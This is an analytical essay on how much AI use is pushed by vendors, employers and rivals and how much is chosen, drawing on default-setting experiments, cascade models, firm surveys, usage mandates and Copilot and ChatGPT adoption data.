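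Some features were on by default or hard to remove. The exercise app Strava began adding AI comments to people's workouts and gave them no way to turn the comments off. YouTube dubbed videos automatically, and viewers could turn this off only one video at a time. Snapchat kept its assistant above all other conversations, even for people who never used it, and did not let them remove it. To refuse a feature, users often had to choose "maybe later." X users had to go through five steps to stop the company from training AI on their data.

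The study doesn't establish how common such designs are. The researchers gathered examples from software they use, people they know and social media, and they give no counts or percentages because, they warn, the collection is not representative. They looked only at AI features, though companies promote other new features with banners and pop-ups too. They did not measure whether the designs increased use. They judge certain defaults to be bad for users partly because of AI's environmental impact, and someone who weighs that impact differently might regard some of the examples as ordinary advertising.

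### What happened when researchers removed a default AI feature

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of a default AI feature by removing it. AI Overviews are summaries that Google shows on many results pages, usually at the top. In early 2026, the researchers recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

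Google produced an overview for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked an average of 0.38 links to outside websites, while people for whom the extension removed it clicked 0.61. On searches without an overview, the two groups behaved much the same, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In an updated analysis, Agarwal and Sen estimated that overviews reduced clicks by 39.8 percent.

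People without overviews searched about as often as people with them and were just as satisfied, and both groups rated Google around 4 out of 5. Over 95 percent of each group either noticed no change or weren't sure. Their answers suggest that many people place almost no value on the overviews, and a default makes the most difference when people have little preference either way. But the survey measured only how people felt about their searches. The overviews may have saved them time, or left them with more wrong answers, without affecting their ratings.

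The extension sent every search by the remaining 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many uninstalled it or found ways around it, and those who stayed rated Google at only about 3. The high dropout rate makes this comparison unreliable, and the true average was probably lower. People seem to tolerate a default that adds AI to a familiar page much more readily than one that replaces the page.

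### One-time choices, repeated use and background AI

Defaults influence a choice most when people make it once and it then takes effect automatically. An employee enrolled in a pension by default saves every payday without doing anything. Providing an email-drafting button by default affects its use less, because the user decides with each email whether to press it.

Suppose that 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees would turn on a drafting assistant themselves, and that 80 of them would use it every week. The vendor then turns it on for everyone, and 900 people leave it on. If only 5 percent of the extra 800 people use it every week, the number of people with the assistant turned on rises from 100 to 900, but the number of weekly users rises only from 80 to 120.

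Use of an AI tool varies widely even when an employer supplies it for the job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, gave customer-service agents an assistant that suggested replies. Some agents used its suggestions much more than others, so the researchers estimated the effect of having the assistant separately from the effect of using it.

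A default can still shape a repeated activity if people have to go through it each time. Every search from a browser's address bar goes to the default search engine unless the user chooses another. A software maker can have a similar effect by putting AI in a feature people already use, as WhatsApp did with its search bar.

AI that runs in the background is more like the pension, and people may not think of it as AI. In *The AI Invisibility Effect*, Kraishan (2026) analysed 1.48 million reviews of 422 mobile apps. AI features were present in 47.4 percent of the apps, but only 11.9 percent of the reviews mentioned AI. Reviewers may notice a feature without writing about it, so this is weaker evidence than the answers Agarwal and Sen got by asking people directly.

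One person's default setting for an AI note-taker can affect everyone else in a meeting. Suppose the note-taker records a six-person meeting if anyone present has it switched on, and each person's setting is independent of the others'. If 10 percent of people have opted in, the chance that a meeting is recorded is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. If the feature is on by default and 60 percent leave it on, the chance is over 99 percent, and the 40 percent who turned it off are still recorded in nearly every meeting they attend.

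Defaults also affect access to data, since a single setting can apply to everything a person stores or publishes. Such a setting can also favour people who want to keep AI out. Website owners can signal that they do not want AI companies to train on their pages, and many of these signals come from platforms that opt out on the owners' behalf. According to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), these defaults account for between 15 and 78 percent of opt-outs, while most owners whose platform leaves the decision to them never opt out. The legal status of many of these opt-outs is uncertain because it is not settled whether a platform's default counts as the owner's own decision.

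## How firms adopt AI because other firms do

A firm can also end up with AI because its rivals have it. Suppose an accounting firm hears that two competitors use an AI assistant, and its partners sign a contract for the same one a week later. The partners chose the assistant themselves, rather than having a vendor add it to their software, but they may have done so without testing it or knowing what they wanted it for.

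The partners' decision counts as supply push if they acted mainly out of fear of their competitors, but not if they took the competitors' choice as evidence that the assistant was useful. Researchers have proposed four reasons for copying: learning, reputation, legitimacy and rivalry. Each reason implies a different answer about what would lead a firm to stop.

### Copying as a way to learn

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how sensible people can all copy the same mistake. Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar result the same year. When the model is applied to firms, they decide one after another whether to adopt a technology that is equally likely to be worth having or not. Each firm gets a private signal, such as the impression left by a short trial. It can see whether earlier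 firms adopted the technology, but not what they learned.

Suppose the technology is worth having and signals are right 70 percent of the time. The first firm follows its signal. The second firm does what the first did if its own signal agrees, and otherwise the evidence is evenly balanced, so it tosses a coin. There are three possible results:

- Both adopt, with probability (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.3 × ½) = 0.595.
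- Both reject, with probability (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7 × ½) = 0.195.
- They make different choices, with probability 0.21.

If the first two firms both adopt, the third adopts even if its own trial went badly, because two adoptions outweigh one bad signal. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third's choice, so it and all later firms adopt for the same reason. Economists call this an *informational cascade*. Two rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If the first two firms choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third firm is in the same position as the first.

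The chance that ten firms decide without starting a cascade is 0.21⁵, or 0.04 percent. In the long run, about 25 percent of cascades are wrong (0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195)). By the same arithmetic, when a technology is not worth having, everyone still ends up adopting it about a quarter of the time. Copying is slightly better than deciding alone, which would be wrong 30 percent of the time. But if eleven firms pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8 percent of the time.

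Cascades go wrong more often when signals are weak. If signals are right 55 percent of the time, about 43 percent of cascades are wrong. Many executives may have little firsthand knowledge of AI, though their staff may know more. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of more than 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which nearly 70 percent used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28 percent never used it.

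Who decides first also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if the first to decide has even slightly better information than the rest, the second copies that decision, and so does everyone after. A whole industry could then be relying on one well-known bank's trial.

A cascade is easy to break because it rests on so little information. After seeing two adoptions, a firm with no other evidence should put the chance that the technology is worth having at about 75 percent. A bad trial of its own lowers this to 57 percent, so it adopts anyway. The figures are the same for the thousandth firm, because the 997 firms between it and the second added no evidence. If a public report that is right only 60 percent of the time then concludes that the technology does not work, a firm whose own trial went badly puts the chance at 47 percent and rejects the technology. The report is less reliable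 than a single firm's trial, but it makes firms act on their own trials again.

This weakens the claim that pushed AI is hard to remove, at least where firms adopted it by inferring its quality from others' choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a village in New Mexico. The share of farmers there growing a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but by 1949 only 3 percent still grew it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

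In the basic model each decision is final, but farmers choose their seed again every year. Bad news about an AI product will put off new customers, but existing ones will leave only if they reconsider and leaving is practical. A firm that renews its subscription every year is in much the same position as the farmers, unless it has rebuilt its work around the product.

### Reputation, legitimacy and rivalry

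Managers may copy other firms to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers worried about their reputations may follow others' investments and ignore their own good information. Able managers all see part of the same truth, while poor ones see only noise, so a manager who agrees with the others looks more able (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides). A manager whose AI project fails shares the blame if the other firms' projects fail too, but looks incompetent if it fails alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers in this model will usually herd even if able managers' information is not linked in this way.

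A manager who copies for this reason may keep an AI system they privately know works badly until respected peers drop theirs. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (2025) models a similar pattern among workers, who may keep using a technology they have discovered is flawed because they do not expect anyone to punish them. The paper argues that generative AI's wide range of uses makes this more likely, because people may study the technology too little and then misuse it.

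Organisations may also copy others to look legitimate to customers, investors and regulators. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field grow alike partly because they imitate one another when they are unsure what works. Eric Abrahamson's *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991) added that inefficient practices can spread this way and efficient ones can disappear. It distinguished fads, which organisations copy from one another, from fashions, which outsiders such as consultants promote. We should expect a firm that adopts AI for appearances to announce more AI than it uses, and to lose interest when the fashion changes.

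Finally, adopting late may cost a firm money. Jennifer Reinganum (1981) studied two identical firms choosing when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. If they commit to dates in advance, they choose different ones, because the second to adopt has less to gain. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985) showed that if the firms can instead react to each other, each may try to adopt first, which moves adoption earlier until going first is no better than going second.

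Suppose being first to adopt is worth 100 to a firm and being second is worth nothing, and that adopting costs 120 in the first year, 90 in the second, 60 in the third and 30 in the fourth. A firm without rivals would wait until the fourth year and make 70. A firm that expects its rival to adopt in the fourth year would adopt in the third and make 40. But then the rival would adopt in the second year and make 10. Neither would adopt in the first year, because it would lose 20. Competition therefore brings adoption forward by two years and cuts the profit from 70 to 10.

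Rivalry leads a firm to copy its competitors' adoption of AI when their adoption makes its own more worthwhile, which economists call strategic complementarity. If AI lets competitors prepare tax returns at half the price, for example, an accounting firm without it will lose clients. Rivalry doesn't always lead to copying, since a firm that has already lost out to its rivals may see no point in adopting.

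Adopting AI to keep up with competitors is much harder to undo than adopting it in an information cascade, where firms copy others because they assume those firms have good reasons. Each firm that gives up AI loses business to those that keep it, even if all of them would be better off without it. News that AI saves no money would still remove the pressure to keep it. But news that it makes mistakes that harm clients might change very little, as long as clients kept choosing the cheaper firm.

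### What executives say about falling behind

Surveys of executives suggest that fear of falling behind is widespread. The consultancy BCG (2026) surveyed 640 chief executives, and half believed their jobs depended on integrating AI successfully in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). BCG also found that Western chief executives were more likely than those in Asia to say their companies were investing to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure. In a separate BCG survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members, 61 percent of the chief executives said their boards were pushing AI too fast, according to The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI*. Chief executives have some reason to blame their boards, but they were at least complaining about pressure, not just expressing a general worry.

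Other surveys are harder to interpret. Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs* describes a survey of 900 chief executives by Dataiku, a company that sells AI software. Of these, 56 percent thought competitors had stronger AI strategies. About half would say so if everyone compared themselves accurately with a typical competitor, so the figure may not reflect anxiety. The 78 percent in the headline are worried about AI projects failing, which could just as well make them cautious. *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs* (Mollman, 2025) describes an earlier Dataiku survey, in which leaders worried about losing their jobs to a chief executive who moved faster on AI.

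BCG sells advice on AI. Cisco, which found similar fears among 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries (Carey, 2026, *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They're Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds*), sells the networking equipment that AI runs on. Companies like these benefit when executives believe that everyone else is hurrying to adopt AI, and publishing such surveys may help spread the fear of falling behind.

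*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, describes a survey of firms in 12 euro area countries by the European Central Bank, which does not sell AI. Among firms using AI, 33 percent said they used it to improve core business processes and 28 percent to improve other processes. Another 15 percent wanted to reduce staff costs, 13 percent to support research and innovation, and 10 percent to offer more products or services. None of the reported reasons concerns competitors, but a firm that adopted AI because a rival had done so could honestly say that it hoped to improve its processes. The survey therefore can't show how many firms copied others.

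### Why copying is hard to detect

Because executives' accounts are unreliable, researchers would like to infer copying from firms' behavior. But similar firms often adopt the same technology at about the same time without copying. If every accounting firm in a town starts using an AI assistant in March, they may have copied one another, or they may have faced the same tax deadline. The vendor of an office suite they all use may also have switched the assistant on that month. Bundling and defaults can therefore look like imitation in the data.

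Even when firms influence each other, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. The economist Charles Manski named this the *reflection problem* in 1993, comparing it to watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to tell which causes the movement. *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024) treats it as separate from the problem of shared conditions. Looking at what peers did earlier helps with the reflection problem, because this month's adoption cannot have caused last month's. But shared conditions could still explain the pattern, because they may have affected some firms sooner.

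*Alumni Networks, Board Characteristics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2026) found, using 2018 data, that Chinese listed companies were more likely to adopt AI if their chairpersons had more alumni ties. The chairpersons may have learned about AI from former classmates. But graduates of leading universities may also run companies that have more money, or more use for AI, and that would have adopted it anyway.

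A convincing study needs something that changes what a firm's peers do, or what the firm believes they do, without affecting the firm in any other way. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) restates Manski's point that without such outside variation, researchers cannot in general use data on peers to learn how a firm responds to them. Chains with branches in several places can provide this variation. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of electronic medical records that used links between American hospitals in the same system but in different markets. If a hospital adopts such records because its parent company is adopting them elsewhere, local conditions are less likely to explain why the hospital across town follows.

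### Experiments that told firms about their rivals

Researchers can also create the variation themselves by telling randomly chosen firms how many of their competitors use AI. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders?*, did this in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries. They first asked each firm to guess what share of similar firms in its own country, and in Germany, France and Italy, had invested in AI. They then gave half the firms the true figures and asked every firm about its plans.

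Most firms underestimated the share of competitors investing in AI, by an average of 14 percentage points for their own country. This is evidence against the idea that executives everywhere overestimate how far ahead their rivals are. Firms that saw the true figures planned to put 10.1 percent of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3 percent for firms that did not. The researchers estimate that when a firm raises its estimate of the share of domestic competitors investing in AI by one percentage point, it raises the share of its own investment planned for AI by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no clear effect.

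The experiment measured plans rather than purchases, and people who have just read that competitors are investing may feel they should say they will too. It also can't fully separate rivalry from learning, because domestic firms are both closer competitors and better guides to what works locally. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response where the domestic market was less concentrated, which suggests that rivalry plays a part.

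A similar experiment in Italy had a different result. Cullen and colleagues told half of about 3,000 firms how many of their competitors used AI and robots. This raised the share planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI, though the study could have missed a modest one. The researchers suggest this may be because many firms were already using AI, or because firms respond more cautiously to a technology that others are still trying out. Responses were, if anything, somewhat larger in more concentrated markets, the opposite of what we would expect if rivalry drove them, but these differences were too imprecise to be conclusive.

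A German experiment followed firms for longer. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025), Menkhoff told some firms about studies in which AI raised productivity and told others how many firms in their industry used it. His registration of the trial, *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), describes this design. Both kinds of information made firms more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. Among firms whose respondent had a lot of authority, those that had become more optimistic were more likely to have adopted AI a year later. So such information can change behaviour as well as plans, but the result does not isolate the effect of hearing about competitors.

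Menkhoff found that hearing about competitors had two separate effects. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, which looks like rivalry. Firms that did not yet use it became more optimistic about their own business. If they had mainly feared their rivals, they would probably have become less optimistic, so they may have taken the news as a sign of what AI could do for them.

These experiments are much better evidence of copying than the executive surveys. They show that beliefs about other firms can affect AI plans, but not what share of existing adoption came from copying. Simulations can't measure that share either. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make decisions for 300 imaginary firms, some more sensitive to their peers than others. Copying in such a simulation partly reflects the researchers' assumptions, so the simulation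 can illustrate how adoption might spread but is not evidence that real firms behave this way.

### When employers require staff to use AI

Once a firm has chosen to adopt AI, whether or not it was copying a rival, its managers may push employees to use it. Fortune reports that employers offer cash bonuses, track how much people use AI and consider that use in performance reviews.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. The assistant could search the company's technical documents and customer records. A salesperson preparing to visit a hospital could use it to write a profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, instead of spending 40 to 60 minutes searching by hand. Yet only 14.8 percent of employees tried the assistant in the first month.

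The company then required everyone to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay, if they kept falling short. In April, 31.2 percent of employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1 percent did so in May.

Much of this use was only for show. Of the employees who used the assistant, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Activity surged at the end of each month. With the help of a language model, checked against human judgements, the researchers classed 31 percent of the queries as repeated or unrelated to work. They counted a query as repeated only if it was identical to an earlier one from the same person that month, so they would have missed repeats in which the employee changed a word.

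After complaints that the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100 in July. It announced the change in a vague memo. 19 branches switched immediately, but 15 were still enforcing the old target in December, which let the researchers compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, or 30 percent. About 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task, so the number of useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales rose by 7 percent among the more than 500 sales staff whose results the researchers could see.

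Local managers decided when to switch, so better-run branches might have switched sooner. But sales in the two sets of branches had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely to explain the result. The study compares a high target with a lower one, so it can't show whether having no target would have been better still. The original mandate probably got many people to try a tool they would otherwise have ignored, since so few had tried it before. It also left the company with usage figures that greatly overstated how much AI was helping.

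American technology companies have had similar trouble. They often measure AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and vendors charge for. According to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, a Meta employee built a ranking of the company's heaviest AI users. The top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, worth about $1.4 million at list prices, and the ranking closed two days after it became public. At Amazon, according to the article, staff climbed a similar ranking by giving AI pointless tasks, and the company shut the ranking down. The article draws partly on other outlets' reports, so its details are less certain than those from the medical-device company.

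In October 2026, Amazon warned its engineers against "tokenmaxxing", or using AI heavily to look productive. The company cautioned in its guidance that treating token use as a performance target can raise costs without improving results, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026).

If firms publish inflated usage figures, they may also mislead one another. A firm may hear that nearly everyone at a competitor uses AI every week, but it cannot tell how many of them were only meeting a quota. In terms of the cascade model, the firm is copying an action that provides even less information than it seems to.

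### The case for copying

A small accounting firm saves money by copying a larger one that has already paid for trials and legal advice. In the cascade example, the third firm has no reason to pay for a trial, because no result would change its decision.

Adopting on thin evidence can also be sensible when missing a good technology costs more than buying a bad one. Suppose an AI assistant would save a firm $40,000 if it worked. If it didn't, the firm would lose $10,000 before giving up on it. The firm should adopt the assistant if its chance of success is above 20 percent, and two competitors' decisions to adopt may well be enough evidence that it is. When AI is improving quickly, a competitor's recent decision may also be a better guide than a firm's own trial from a year ago. But rapid improvement can also be a reason to wait if changing products later would be expensive.

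Firms may even copy each other too little. Ferrando and colleagues report that about 80 percent of firms in the European survey underestimated how many of their competitors had adopted AI, and suggest that publishing adoption figures could speed up its spread. Whether faster adoption would be good depends on whether the first adopters were right to adopt.

These arguments best support the conclusion that a product is useful. A competitor's decision to adopt the product is much weaker evidence that it is safe for another firm's clients, because the competitor may hold different data, have made different promises about confidentiality, or have staff who check the assistant's work more carefully. The competitor may also never have checked whether the product was safe. If each firm assumes that the others have examined a product's security, a thousand firms could be relying on one or two reviews.

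## How much AI use is pushed and how much is chosen

Most of the people AI reaches probably had it pushed on them, but most of the time people spend working with it is probably by choice. Nobody has measured either share directly, because usage records show that someone used a feature but not why they started using it. Any estimate also depends heavily on what counts as use.

### What counts as using AI

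Imagine a firm of 1,000 employees whose office software now includes an AI assistant. Over a month, 600 only see the summaries it places above long emails, and 300 press its button, on an average of two days each. The other 100 ignore it and use a chatbot they found themselves, on an average of 12 days each.

| Measure | Pushed | Chosen | Pushed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw anything an AI wrote | 900 | 100 | 90% |
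| People who asked an AI for something | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Days of use, added up over everyone who asked | 600 | 1,200 | 33% |

Published figures can also mix pushed use with chosen use. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported 900 million monthly users of "AI features" in its products, but only 150 million for its Copilot assistants. The larger number could include many people who only saw an automatic summary.

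Even a count of people who chose to use a product can include some who hardly use it. An OpenAI report described by VentureBeat counts anyone who logged in at least once in 30 days as a monthly active user. Of these users, 19 percent had never tried ChatGPT's data analysis feature, compared with 3 percent of daily users. Licence counts are an even weaker measure of use, since they show only what an employer bought.

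Task and token counts measure the work people do with AI more closely, but quotas can inflate both, as they did at the Chinese medical-device company. Token counts also rise when a model starts writing longer answers.

Willingness to pay is good evidence of choice when people spend their own money. An employer's purchase shows only that the employer wanted the product, and the price of a bundle doesn't show what anyone would pay for the AI in it. Spending can also result from a default setting. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned to switch on usage-based billing from 1 December 2026 for the Copilot licences it sells to small and midsize businesses. Customers who don't want it have to get the spending limit set to zero.

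### AI that people went looking for

ChatGPT had almost 800 million weekly users in 2025, compared with about 20 million for Copilot, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft reportedly 'struggling' to convince companies to buy Copilot*. Microsoft could put Copilot in front of everyone who used Windows or Office, while most ChatGPT users had to visit a website or install an app. Many office workers had already tried ChatGPT at home before Microsoft began selling Copilot to their employers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is struggling to sell Copilot to corporations*. Some no doubt tried it because other people were talking about it, but they still had to look for it.

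People who seek out chatbots differ from those who don't. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, 80 percent of whom had used a chatbot in the past year. The participants were volunteers recruited largely online, so that percentage doesn't represent Italy as a whole, but the differences between users and non-users are more informative. People aged 65 or over made up 16 percent of users and 41 percent of non-users, while graduates made up 73 percent of users and 54 percent of non-users. An automatic AI summary can reach a retired person who would never open a chatbot, so pushing AI on people probably adds the most users in the groups least likely to choose it.

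Employees also bring in AI that their employers didn't provide. An MIT study reported by Fortune (2025) found that only 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while employees at over 90 percent regularly used personal tools for work. The study drew on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. The 90 percent is a share of companies, so a company with only a handful of such employees would count. ChatGPT is also the app that employees most often buy and charge to their employer, according to figures from the software-management company Zylo cited in *Would you like AI with that?* (Thompson, 2026).

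Two Gallup results give a rough minimum for this kind of use in the United States. *Workplace AI Just Hit a Tipping Point*, by de Boer, reports that Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in the first quarter of 2026 and found that 50 percent used AI at work at least occasionally and 13 percent used it daily. In the same quarter, 41 percent of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools, according to a Gallup passage quoted by Human Progress. So at least 9 percent of employees, or 18 percent of those who used AI at work, used it even though they did not think their organisation had introduced any. Some of them may have been using a feature that arrived in an update, which they might not have counted as AI their organisation had "integrated".

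Scientists have more freedom than most employees to ignore a tool they don't like. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that nearly half used AI every day. Google sells AI and may welcome this result, but so many scientists are unlikely to use AI daily just because they noticed a button for it.

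### How many people with Copilot use it

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good test of push because Microsoft already supplies software to most of the people it wants to reach. The full version costs extra, and Microsoft counts sales in seats, each a licence for one person. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported to investors over 30 million paid Copilot seats, twice the 15 million that Foley (2026) reported in January. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million in October, when Microsoft gave no new Copilot total. The July Copilot figure is about 6 percent of the October Microsoft 365 figure, which probably slightly understates Copilot's share because Microsoft will have sold more Copilot seats since July.

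Most of the other 94 percent also have some AI. Business customers with an eligible plan automatically get Copilot Chat, a free version with limited access to their work data, according to Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (2026). According to Foley, Microsoft said in January that "multiples more" people used the free chat than had paid seats, which would mean at least 30 million users. That is still a small share of the people who could have used it.

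Paid seats are mostly evidence that employers chose Copilot. Most large organisations test it on a limited scale before deciding whether to buy it widely, according to Forrester's *The Copilot Reality Check*, which gives the example of an Australian bank that tried a few hundred licences. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which, Microsoft says, it saved participants an average of 43 minutes a day. But some recent growth comes from discounts and bundling, which make the decision to buy easier. Many customers get discounts of 20 to 40 percent, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm. Microsoft has also sold millions of seats of E7, a new suite that combines Copilot with its security and management tools.

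The share of people with a paid seat who use it is much less clear. A figure of 20 to 30 percent in a given week circulated in mid-2026. Digital Trends attributes it to surveys of businesses, while IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* attributes it to an internal memo by Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the figure deserves little weight until someone publishes the memo or the surveys.

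Thompson's unsourced claim that only 36 percent of people with access to Copilot use it is even less reliable. Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* reports the same number, but as the share of people *aware* of Copilot who use it monthly, compared with about 57 percent for ChatGPT and Gemini. Many people have heard of a product that they don't have at work, so the survey figure does not measure how many people with access to Copilot use it.

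Microsoft's own description sounds far more favourable. It told investors in July that customers now reach "high usage" within days of deployment, which it defined as more than 80 percent of a customer's users being active in a month. Weekly use could still be quite low. If a random 30 percent of employees used Copilot each week, 76 percent would use it at least once in four weeks (1 − 0.7⁴). The same people tend to come back, which would lower the monthly figure, but even 80 percent monthly use doesn't show that most employees use Copilot regularly.

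Use is rising quickly, though. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October that daily Copilot users had grown by nearly 50 percent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but he did not say how many there were (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Figures from the first half of 2026 may therefore understate how much people now use Copilot.

### What workers pick when they have several assistants

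Usage is better evidence that employees want a pushed assistant when they have others to choose from. The research firm Recon Analytics surveyed more than 150,000 Americans who had paid AI subscriptions. Where Copilot was the only assistant available at work, 68 percent used it, according to Moneywise's *Satya Nadella paid $650M to recruit his AI chief*. When ChatGPT was also available, 18 percent chose Copilot, and when both ChatGPT and Gemini were available, 8 percent did.

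Any product loses users when alternatives appear, but if workers had no preference, Copilot would have kept about half of them against one rival and a third against two. Differences between the workplaces weaken the comparison. An employer may add ChatGPT because its staff dislike Copilot, which would make Copilot look less popular than it is elsewhere. Moneywise also overstates the result in concluding that nine out of ten of the people Microsoft can reach choose competitors, since most of those people don't have three assistants to choose from and many use none.

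DeskTime, which makes time-tracking software, found a similar pattern in 2026. Gemini accounted for 14 percent of the office time it recorded on AI tools, Claude for 9 percent and Copilot for about 1 percent, according to TechRadar (2026). This tracking may miss Copilot use inside Word or Outlook, where Microsoft most wants people to use it.

People can also come to value AI they did not ask for, as did the Google users who came to prefer Bing. Microsoft reports that 20,000 civil servants received Copilot in a UK government trial, and over 80 percent of those surveyed said they wouldn't want to give it up. After the trial, nine of the 12 departments paid to keep their licences, which is stronger evidence of preference than staff wanting to keep a tool that was free to them. Microsoft has an interest in these results.

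When employers push an AI assistant at work, people may also use it more at home. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* found that personal use of Copilot was 10 percentage points higher among people who encountered it at work than among people who did not. The difference was 4 points for ChatGPT, which many people would have used at home anyway. The workplace may not have caused the whole difference, because people who work with Copilot may differ from others in other ways.

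### Use inside organisations that bought ChatGPT

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that an employer pays for and administers. These organisations had to seek out a separate product, so they contrast usefully with those that received an assistant in an update. OpenAI employs three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors.

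The researchers used OpenAI's account records from January 2024 to March 2026. For 1,764 organisations, they could match some users to job titles and examine about 17 million messages six months after adoption. An automated system sorted a smaller set of 8.7 million messages by task, so that nobody had to read them. The researchers also linked accounts to the finances of 417 listed American companies and compared adopters with companies that had no such account.

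Large companies were much more likely to adopt AI. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for non-adopters. Companies that had previously invested more per employee in research, software and general business functions such as administration were also more likely to adopt, although some of these links weakened when the researchers excluded technology and research-heavy industries. This fits the idea that choosing AI takes staff who can evaluate it. It may also mean that smaller firms are more likely to encounter AI first as a feature of software they already have, but the study lacks the comparable data on small private firms needed to confirm this.

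Use within the organisations was broad but uneven. At the average organisation, managers and directors made up about 24 percent of weekly users, executives 10 percent and early-career workers 7 percent. Early-career workers who used ChatGPT sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average. Executives, who are the most likely to have approved the purchase, therefore used ChatGPT less than many of the people they bought it for. More than half of weekly users used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half for technical digital work, but many messages fitted none of the main categories. Employees seem to have found many uses of their own, as we would expect if they were choosing when to use it.

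The study provides less information about how many people with access use the product. The researchers did not know how many employees each organisation had in each role, so they could not work out what share of its managers or trainees used ChatGPT. They also could not see use through personal accounts.

The amount of text that ChatGPT produced for these customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025, output rose nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. This suggests that people kept finding the product useful after their employer bought it. But output accelerated in early 2026 at both old and new customers, and Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected them all at once. If that was a new model that wrote longer answers, for example, part of the increase would not reflect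 more use by employees.

### How much employers' encouragement matters

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) gives a better idea of how many employees would use AI without their employer's involvement. The two economists surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including teaching, accounting and software development. They then linked the answers to official records of the workers' jobs and pay.

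When employers encouraged chatbot use, 83 percent of workers used chatbots, compared with 47 percent when employers did not. If encouragement caused the whole gap, 36 of every 83 users at encouraging workplaces, or 43 percent, used chatbots because of their employer, and the other 57 percent would have used them anyway. The effect of encouragement is probably smaller, because employers are more likely to encourage AI where staff already like it or have more use for it.

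More people used chatbots, but they saved only about 3 percent of their working time on average, and the registers showed no clear effect on earnings or hours. Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024, so that estimate of time saved is out of date. The gap in use may also have narrowed as more people have tried AI on their own.

### Which AI is pushed, and for whom

The evidence suggests roughly this division:

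| Kind of AI | Consumers | Employees | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic summaries in search, email and meetings | Pushed | Pushed | Mostly pushed |
| Assistant buttons in existing software | Pushed access, chosen use | Pushed access, chosen use | Mostly pushed |
| Assistants that employers buy separately | – | Pushed by the employer, though many would choose one | Mostly chosen |
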